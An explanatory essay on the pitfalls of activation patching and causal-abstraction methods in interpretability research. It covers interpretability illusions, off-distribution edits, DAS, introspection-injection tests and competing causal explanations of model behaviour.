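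Suppose a researcher thinks a concept lies along v = (1, 1)/√2 and patches the component along v from the second input into the first. That component is 1/√2 in (1, 0) and −1/√2 in (−1, 0), so the patch adds −√2v = (−1, −1). The activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output falls from 0 to −1. This makes v seem to carry the concept, but the output depends only on x₂, which did not vary until the researcher edited it.

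Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call a direction like x₁ causally disconnected and one like x₂ dormant. The patch measures a difference along the disconnected direction and writes it into the dormant one.

In their toy network, the illusory edit gives the same answer as the correct one. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x again. Since the second number is always 0, the output normally depends on x only through the third. Replacing the third number for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching between the same inputs along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which also gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third number hasn't changed.

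To look for the illusion in a real model, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the sentence stops before naming the recipient. The model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

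Makelov and colleagues searched for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They ran the search in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers per position but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later.

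The table shows the percentage of the correct name's lead in score that each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What the researchers patched | Lead removed | Model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
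| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Editing one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the lead, yet replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. If the MLP normally carried the signal, replacing the whole activation should have reduced the lead at least as much. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

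### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, defend it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many numbers.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the three-number network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1), which corresponds to the number that carries the whole signal. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched an input of 5 into an input of 1 using only the second part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the accepted direction as an illusion too.

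That result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues left (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45, and a patch along such a short vector moves the activation only a fifth of the way. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the accepted direction passes. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes it.)

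The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the illusory direction also passes it. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so removing the disconnected part of either vector and rescaling leaves the same direction. In the two-number example, the illusory direction does fail the test. Removing the disconnected part of (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and patching along (0, 1) changes nothing because x₂ is 0 for both inputs.

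A deeper difficulty, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, is that rotating the coordinates of the three-number network puts the illusory direction in the place of the accepted one. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways, and see no reason to call only one of those ways real. Makelov and colleagues, who had anticipated this objection, argue that a transformer's parts do recognizably different jobs, so an explanation shouldn't mix them freely. They also find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

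The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP edit worked at all. Wu and colleagues treat its 4 percent success rate as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They add that the lead can be a misleading measure, because an edit that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent removes about half of the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that the lead is the better measure, because models often spread a signal over several components, and three components with this much influence would change the answer. The stricter measure, top-1 success, is the relevant one for the experiments in Claude, and by that measure the MLP edit nearly always fails.

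It is harder to dismiss a second experiment on these grounds. Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that the search fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so it would be surprising if the search failed to find one. They recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

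The measurements agree despite the argument over words. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the sentences about names and got a success rate of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP.

### How exposed J-lens vectors are

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for concepts in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it. A signal from an earlier component can bypass an edit to an MLP, but within a token position it can't bypass an edit to the residual stream. The J-lens swaps already edit the residual stream.

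The way the J-lens makes its vectors gives further protection. Each vector is an average slope, and the slope is zero along any direction that never affects the output, so the vector can't contain any part of such a direction. In the two-number example, the slope of the output is (0, 1), not (1, 1), and patching along (0, 1) would correctly do nothing. Makelov and colleagues tested a slope-based direction in GPT-2, calculated from the attention of the heads that copy the name. Patching along it removed 111.5 percent of the lead, and still removed 106.5 percent without the direction's disconnected part.

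Gurnee and colleagues also didn't fit the vectors for "spider" and "ant" to the question about legs, so the objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment doesn't apply to theirs.

A subtler version of the illusion remains possible because the J-lens averages over many texts. Suppose the vector for "spider" has one part that affects stories about haunted houses and another that affects questions about legs. In a question about legs, the activation might contain a lot of the first part and none of the second. The swap would then measure "spider" mostly from the first part, which is irrelevant to the question, but change the second, which affects the answer. Removing disconnected directions wouldn't reveal this, since both parts affect some text. A difference between average activations, such as the one used in the arithmetic timing test, is more vulnerable to the illusion because it includes anything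 that accompanies the concept, whether or not later layers use it.

Even an illusory edit can show how the layers after it work. In GPT-2, the edited MLP wrote a false signal about the order of the names, and the heads that normally read this signal responded to it. Similarly, if replacing "France" with "China" gives the right capital, language and continent, later layers must be able to look up facts about a country from the edited activation, because an accidental route is very unlikely to contain all three facts. But if the edit is illusory, the unedited model may not have used "France" at that place.

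### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-number example, the patch created (0, −1), an activation that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how common such off-distribution activations are and when they matter. They compared original and edited activations for several methods, including differences between averages, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS. All of these methods moved activations away from ordinary ones, even when the edits changed the model's behavior as intended.

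An edit can produce an activation that never occurs in ordinary text and still be harmless. It may move the activation in a direction that later layers ignore, or combine values that are ordinary separately but never occur together. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number that is 1 in texts about small animals and 3 in texts about large ones. Changing the 3 to a 1 while the model processes a text about a large animal creates a new combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

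The harmful cases involve a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues give a small example with two classes, A and B. Each class has two ordinary activations, and each activation is a list of four numbers. Three units take these numbers as input, and each outputs zero if its total is negative. The network answers A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. The edit adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which should change the answer from B to A.

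| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B edited, first case: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B edited, second case: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

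Both edits produce the predicted answer. In the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active otherwise. In the second, the network recognizes A with unit 1, as it sometimes does on ordinary inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that both edits reproduce how the network recognizes A.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking an edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations. In the first case this mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the change to A disappears, which they take as confirmation that the change depended on the hidden pathway. But the second edited activation has the same nearest mixture, so its change disappears too, although it used only unit 1. This happens because the network doesn't classify the midpoint between its two A activations as A. The check can therefore reject a route that the network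 uses. They also recommend looking for newly active units, which separates the two cases correctly.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number that the context supplies. After the edit in the first case, the network still answers A when this number is 0.7, but answers C when it is 0.8. No ordinary activation leads to C when the number is below 1. Testing the edit only at 0.7 would have missed this effect. In *JLence*, replacing France with China in a language model also changed the model's answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, which is a reason to test edits on unrelated questions.

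### A training loss that keeps edits closer to normal

Grant and colleagues propose a way to reduce the problem when researchers train the direction they edit, as in DAS. For each edit, they collect ordinary activations that already have the intended values, such as activations from texts about ants, and average them. They then add a penalty for ending up far from this average:

L_CL = ½‖ẑ − z‖² − ½ cos(ẑ, z).

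Here ẑ is the edited part of the activation, z is the same part of the average, and cos is their cosine similarity. The penalty is small when the two have similar lengths and directions. A setting ε controls how much it counts compared with the usual goal of producing the intended answer:

L_total = εL_CL + L_DAS.

In a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes, replacing the usual goal with the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between edited and ordinary activations from 0.043 to 0.024. The success rate changed little, from 98.1 to 97.7 percent. The penalty also helped when the edit was fitted on some classes and tested on others.

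The method penalizes both harmless and harmful changes, and Grant and colleagues say they can't reliably tell them apart. Averages can also be poor targets, as the midpoint in their example shows. The J-lens doesn't train its vectors to produce an answer, so researchers couldn't simply add the penalty to it, but they could compare a swapped activation with ordinary ones from texts about ants.

### What a double-strength swap risks

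In the earlier example, an activation contained 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". An ordinary swap changes these to 0.5 of "spider" and 2 of "ant". An activation from a text about ants might well contain similar amounts, but it would be unusual to find them combined with everything the swap leaves unchanged, such as traces of "web" and "spins". This resembles the harmless case of ordinary values in a new combination, but it isn't guaranteed to be harmless.

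The double-strength swap sets "spider" to −1 and "ant" to 3.5. These amounts may be outside the normal range, which makes a hidden pathway more likely because some units output zero when their total is negative. For example, a unit that computes "ant" minus "spider" minus 3 has a total of −1.5 after the ordinary swap and 1.5 after the double-strength one. It therefore becomes active only after the stronger edit, and may never be active on real text.

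Doubling the edit's strength helped in Claude but hurt in Ouro. The extra successes in Claude could occur because the stronger edit makes up for an imprecise vector, or because it produces the answer through a route that opens only at high strength. The success count can't show which explanation is right. Recording which units the edit activates, and whether ordinary texts about the new concept ever activate them, would help distinguish them.

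The problem is probably greater for some feature edits. Grant and colleagues point out that some interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the Dallas experiment, multiply feature values by up to 15. The successful J-lens swaps in Gemma 3 4B changed the activation by only 1 to 5 percent of its length. Small edits can still activate a hidden pathway if a unit is close to its threshold, but they are less likely to.

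### When other parts of the model compensate

Backup components cause the opposite error by making a real effect look small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, in which normally inactive components in later layers take over when researchers ablate an earlier component. For example, the GPT-2 circuit for names has backup heads that act somewhat like the heads that normally copy the name.

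Suppose the concept "spider" adds 4 points to the score for the answer "8". When a researcher ablates the concept, a backup component adds 3 points that it didn't add before. The score falls by only 1, so the researcher underestimates the concept's contribution by three quarters.

A similar problem affects swaps even without a special backup component. In Ouro, for example, later passes rebuilt the original concept from the text. A failed edit in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

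Compensation is less likely to explain a *successful* swap. A backup that reconstructs "spider" would push the answer back toward "8", not toward "6".

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If changing a layer makes a model give a new fact, that doesn't show that the layer stored the old one. Hase and colleagues (2023) found this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small permanent change to one MLP. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of the result, ROME works whether or not the fact is present in the weights it changes.

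The dormant directions offer an explanation. ROME changes the MLP's output weights from W to

W′ = W + abᵀ.

The vector b measures how strongly the activation matches the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the MLP then adds the vector a, multiplied by that strength, to the residual stream. This can push the model toward "Rome" even if that MLP never contributed to "Paris".

Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by editing a single direction of the MLP's activation. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, with 1 meaning complete certainty. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001, so the edit had depended on information that the MLP's output weights normally discard.

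This is a problem only when someone uses the edit's success to locate the original fact, not when the aim is to change the fact. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to update others that logically depend on it. Swapping "France" for "China" did better in this respect.

The swaps in Gemma 3 4B showed a similar mismatch for concepts. In questions like the one about Dallas, the state was readable at the last word, but swapping it usually worked only at the city's name. A lens can suggest where to try a swap, but the place where a concept is easiest to read may not be where editing it changes the answer.

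### Steering that works only at some settings

Edits to learned features can also give the predicted result for the wrong reason, because researchers can choose the feature, layer and strength after seeing the output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders published by others. They reproduced basic examples of finding features and steering with them, but the results were sensitive to the layer, strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

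Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, not by its effect on the output, and then use steering to check the label. In one example, Anthropic asked a model for the best way to reach a nearby grocery store. Holding a feature for "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum value changed the answer from walking to walking across a bridge.

If such a check succeeds at one strength and fails at others, the success is weaker evidence for the label. Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths for a feature with the wrong label, and each has a 10 percent chance of producing text that fits the label by coincidence. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Fixing the strength in advance, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their 50 questions, avoids this problem.

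Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling model outputs. Their results support caution about steering with sparse autoencoder features, but don't show that all concept edits are equally fragile, because a J-lens swap uses a different vector and removes the old concept as it adds the new one.

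### Asking a model whether it notices an edit

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test in which the predicted answer is a report about the edit itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told Claude that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, they steered the model toward a concept during the question and the answer. For example, they subtracted the activation for a control text from the activation for a text in capital letters. When they injected the difference, Claude reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting.

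Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. In successful cases, Claude reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

Lindsey's paper sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state, and it must not come from reading the model's own output. The model must also represent the fact that it has the thought, instead of just translating the thought into words. A model steered toward "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" only because steering made "love" the most likely next word. The experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth condition. Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought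 provides indirect evidence, because a push toward "love" doesn't by itself favor "yes".

But an injection might make "yes" more likely without the model detecting it. Suppose any strong injection makes the model less certain and raises the probability of "yes" from zero to 20 percent, whatever the question. The model would then appear to detect 20 percent of injections. The 100 trials without an injection can't rule this out, because they don't show how an injection affects answers to other questions. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this in open models by checking whether injections also increase "yes" answers to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that the models meet neither of its two criteria for introspection.

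If a model names the right concept, that is evidence against a general bias toward answering "yes". *Latent Introspection* (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which concepts were injected into an earlier part of the context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the prompt had only made the model more willing to answer "yes", false alarms should have risen much more.

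The researchers also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected, and this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers contained about a third of the possible information. The researchers consider this enough to rule out generic noise. It doesn't rule out a simpler mechanism, in which the injected concept becomes prominent in the context and the model names it when asked, as it would name a topic mentioned in the text.

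The wording of the prompt has a large effect on whether the Qwen model reports an injection. In a post about their paper, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the same researchers write that the model denies an injection when asked plainly, but that inaccurate, vague and even poetic prompts also increase detection. The logit lens showed signs of detection inside the model that weakened in the last layers, so a denial doesn't show that the injection left no detectable trace. Similarly, an unchanged top answer doesn't show that a swap had no effect.

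In December, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller examined how models' tendency to deny having mental states affects their reports, and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-observation. He doesn't consider the question settled, partly because outsiders can't examine the most promising models directly. Since similar behavior in open models often has simpler explanations, he thinks researchers with access to the stronger models have to show that those models are different.

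## What causal theory requires of an explanation based on edits

An edit can turn "8" into "6" by changing the concept the model uses, by inserting the answer, or by activating a pathway that ordinary text never does. The new answer is the same in all three cases, so researchers need the stricter standard that causal theory provides. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model, work out what it predicts for many edits, and count how often the network's output matches the prediction.

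### The hypothesis as a small model

The hypothesis behind the spider-to-ant experiment has three variables:

clue → animal → number of legs.

Each arrow stands for a rule. The first rule turns "spins webs" into spider, "lives in a hill with its queen" into ant, and "barks" into dog. The second turns spider into 8, ant into 6 and dog into 4.

The small model has no arrow directly from the clue to the number, so it gives 6 if we force the animal to be an ant and leave the clue at "spins webs". A network that had only memorized that web-spinning goes with eight legs would still answer 8.

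### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the matching test for a network, the interchange intervention, in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). It needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, say the sentence about the animal that barks, and records the part of the activation that supposedly represents the animal. Then the researcher runs the network on the base, the sentence about spinning webs, and overwrites the same part with the recorded values. This is activation patching plus a prediction that the network will answer 4, as the small model does after the same exchange.

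Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the edited network gives the answer that the small model predicts. Three clues make nine pairs. Here are some invented results:

| Base sentence | Animal taken from the spider sentence | From the ant sentence | From the dog sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Ant | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Dog | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The small model predicts 8, 6 and 4 in every row. The network's output differs from these predictions twice. The spider sentence still gives 8 after receiving the dog, and the dog sentence still gives 4 after receiving the ant. The accuracy is therefore 7 out of 9, or 78 percent. But in three of the seven successes, the base and the source are the same sentence, so the exchange changed nothing. These pairs only show that the network can answer the ordinary question. Without them, the accuracy is 4 out of 6.

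The choice of animals also matters. With an ant, a bee, a beetle and a spider, an edit that did nothing would score 10 out of 16, because three of the four have six legs. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an edit that does nothing.

A worse problem is that the nine pairs can't show whether the copied value represents the animal or the number of legs. A researcher who copied "4" from the dog sentence instead of "dog" would also get a perfect score. To separate the two, the small model needs a second input, a question that asks either for the number of legs or for the class of animal (arachnid, insect or mammal). This gives six sentences and 36 pairs. Copying the animal should give the right answer in all 36. Copying the answer works only in the 18 pairs where both sentences ask the same question. In the rest it produces the wrong kind of answer,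 such as "mammal" where a number belongs. The France-to-China test, which used one swap for several questions, relies on the same logic.

### Why the J-lens swap is a different kind of edit

The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges two amounts already in the activation. It has no source run, so it is not an interchange intervention. In the earlier example, the spider sentence contained 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", and the swap reversed them. An interchange intervention would write in the values from a source run on another sentence. For example, a sentence about ants might have produced 0.3 units of "spider" and 1.6 of "ant".

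Geiger and colleagues' construction gives an intermediate variable a value only for activations that some input produces. A double-strength swap leaves −1 unit of "spider". If no sentence produces that amount, no animal in the small model corresponds to it.

Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful interchange analysis implies control over the network, but the converse isn't true. Steering can push an activation to values it never takes without intervention. They argue that experiments relying only on such edits may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how it reasons. An ordinary J-lens swap falls between steering and interchange, since it uses amounts from a real run but assigns them to the wrong concepts.

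Researchers could easily close this gap by running a sentence about ants through the model, recording its amounts of "spider" and "ant", and writing both into the spider sentence. If this worked about as often as the swap, the missing source run would hardly matter.

### When a small model is a faithful simplification

Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, a broader theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. A researcher first sorts the network's numbers into groups, one for each variable of the simple model and one for everything left over. Each group except the leftovers has a rule that translates its numbers into a value such as "spider". The groups and rules together make up an alignment.

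The small model H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

for every edit I that the alignment covers. "Solve" means running a model and listing the values of all its variables. τ translates the network's values into those of the small model, and ω translates the edit. On the left, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the edit first and run the small model. Both routes must lead to the same place.

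The condition covers every variable, not just the output. After an edit to the animal, the translated state must contain the original clue, the new animal and the new number. Interchange accuracy usually compares only the final answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the full condition is met.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that meets this requirement. The network receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. Their small model checks each pair, then compares the two results. If the input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If we then replace the result for the first pair with "no match", copied from another input, the answer should become "true", although the input shapes haven't changed. With three shapes and four places, there are 81 possible inputs.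 The network and the small model agree on all 81³, or 531,441, combinations of an original input and two source inputs, one for each replaced result.

Researchers can't test every possible sentence on Claude, and swaps inside it fail too often for an exact match. The theory has an approximate version for such cases. A researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the model's result and the result the explanation predicts, a probability for each edit, and a way of summarizing the scores, such as the average. Interchange accuracy is the special case in which similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one.

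The score depends heavily on the probabilities. In the 192 swaps on Claude, the success rate was 88 percent for countries and zero for number words. "Approximately faithful" is therefore a claim about a particular collection of questions, and a researcher can raise or lower the score by changing the collection.

The small model must also have the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, if every insect leads to the answer 6, the variable that matters for the leg question may be "insect", and "ant" may be just one example of an insect.

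### Learning which directions to exchange

So far, the researcher has had to know which part of the activation represents the animal. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used in their experiments on GPT-2, finds that part by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS, which rotates the activation into new coordinates, exchanges some of them between source and base, and rotates the result back.

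For a two-number example, suppose the animal lies along (0.6, 0.8) and everything else along (−0.8, 0.6). The base activation (2, 11) then has an animal coordinate of 10 and a remainder of 5. The source activation (7, 1) has an animal coordinate of 5 and a remainder of −5. Putting the source's 5 in place of the base's 10 gives

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1, 7).

Copying single neurons from the source into the base could not have produced this edit, because it would leave the first number at either 2 or 7 and the second at either 11 or 1.

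At the start of training, the rotation is a guess. For each pair of inputs, the method makes the exchange and compares the network's output with the small model's answer y. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(y | base, exchange from source),

which is small when the edited network gives y a high probability. The network's own weights never change.

In the original method, researchers chose how many coordinates to exchange by trying different numbers by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the approach to the language model Alpaca, replaced this search with a mask. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source, and training sets the weights along with the rotation.

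Even a perfect score doesn't establish what the exchanged part represents. The 2023 paper that introduced DAS reported perfect alignments for two relations: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The representation of entailment turned out to consist of representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not break down this way. The entailment network had therefore passed the test with a part that stored which words it had seen.

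DAS uses both the question about legs and the answer that the researchers hope to see, whereas the J-lens uses neither. A single direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions has 4,999 numbers to adjust, so DAS can easily find a direction that works on its training pairs only because it was fitted to them. This kind of fitting can't explain why a J-lens swap gives the predicted answer, although researchers can still choose the layers and the strength. However, J-lens failures are harder to interpret. If DAS finds nothing after a thorough search, the concept probably doesn't lie along a few directions in that layer, but a failed J-lens swap may only mean that the vector was slightly off.

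### Maps that can make anything fit

DAS uses rotations, so it can only find concepts that lie along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, including a strongly curved one. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls a learned map of this kind an alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the standard empty. If researchers may use any map, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

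- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The second and third assumptions explain how the trick works. If every sentence has its own activation, a flexible map can act as a lookup table and label each activation "spider", "ant" or "dog". After the exchange, the map can return whichever activation makes the network output the required number. The network need not represent animals, because the map contains all the knowledge about them.

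Researchers have found such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the sentences about two people from the GPT-2 experiments. They used a small causal model whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. A curved map reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On a task like the one with pairs of shapes, curved maps exceeded 80 percent on an untrained network, where guessing gives 50 percent.

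Conclusions about where a trained network holds intermediate results also depended on the map. With rotations, accuracy on that task fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were no longer there, but with a curved map it stayed almost perfect in every layer.

The theorem does not apply to the J-lens swap, which uses two fixed vectors and no trained map. It mainly rules out one way of making the failed swaps work. If researchers trained increasingly flexible maps until the 48 failed swaps of number words succeeded, they would learn little about how Claude represents numbers.

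One reply is to allow only straight directions. Some evidence supports this. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations became more accurate as the model improved at the task during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favors rotations, but say they can't justify it formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may learn part of the answer.

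According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a curved representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences have them. This may be partly because most methods search only for straight directions. Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave the question open and treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

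Testing on new cases is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the accuracy was low. They describe the theorem's perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting. Holding out sentences without also holding out names would have missed the problem, because the maps in the main experiments did well on unseen sentences. For the leg question, a map trained on spiders, ants and dogs should also work on crabs and ducks.

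### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even with strict limits on the map, more than one explanation can fit. Consider a rival to the small model of the spider question:

clue → class of animal → number of legs.

Arachnids have eight legs, insects have six, and most mammals, including dogs, have four. If the only animals tested are a spider, an ant and a dog, this model predicts the same results as the original. More questions about these animals would not distinguish the two models, because each class contains only one animal. A researcher would have to add a bee and ask about something that differs between bees and ants, such as what the animal makes.

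Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such rivals were in networks small enough to check completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and accept either.

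The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the network's units with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then worked in the other direction, looking first for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the matches to one either.

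The number of competing explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four, with no clear drop after that. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they may allow far fewer competing explanations than a network that only computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

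They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that works. This isn't enough for the spider question, which is meant to find out which intermediate concept the model uses. "Ant" and "insect" are also equivalent only when the question is about legs.

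An assumption about the concepts themselves can also reduce the number of rival explanations. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues consider a model that guesses from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. Its answer depends on occupation and, for middle-income jobs, on gender. They assume that for certain pairs of behaviors, there is exactly one concept whose exchange alone can switch the model from one behavior to the other. With a further assumption about how concepts determine behavior, they prove that their method finds the true concepts, apart from their order and scale.

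On artificial data with two concepts, the learned concepts correlated with the true ones at 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for methods that don't make the assumption. Researchers can't check whether the assumption holds for a real language model.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) criticizes causal interpretations that go further than the evidence. It argues that interventions support claims about how an edit affects some measure of behavior over a set of prompts. "The model works out that the animal is a spider and then recalls its legs" is a much stronger claim. Each row of this table needs the evidence in the rows above it as well as its own.

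| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This change altered this output | The same input with and without the edit |
| Edits of this kind usually produce the predicted output | Many questions with randomly chosen replacements, settings fixed in advance, and random edits of equal size |
| The edit changes the concept and doesn't just insert the answer | The same edit gives the right answers to different questions, takes effect before an edit to the answer does, and leaves unrelated questions alone |
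| The unedited model uses what the edit changed | Values from ordinary runs work too, the edit opens no unusual pathway, and removing the concept does more harm than an equally large removal of something else |
| The model normally computes the answer through this concept | The concept carries most of the clue's effect on the answer, in a representative sample of questions, and rival concepts predict the results less well |

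To get from the third claim to the fourth, researchers must show what later layers do with a concept on ordinary text, not only what they *can* do with it. Ablation helps, but Geiger and colleagues note that it tests only whether a model uses the concept. The small model behind an ablation has just an on-off switch for the concept, with no values such as "spider" and "ant". Researchers therefore also need interchange interventions, to show that changing the value changes the answer in the right way.

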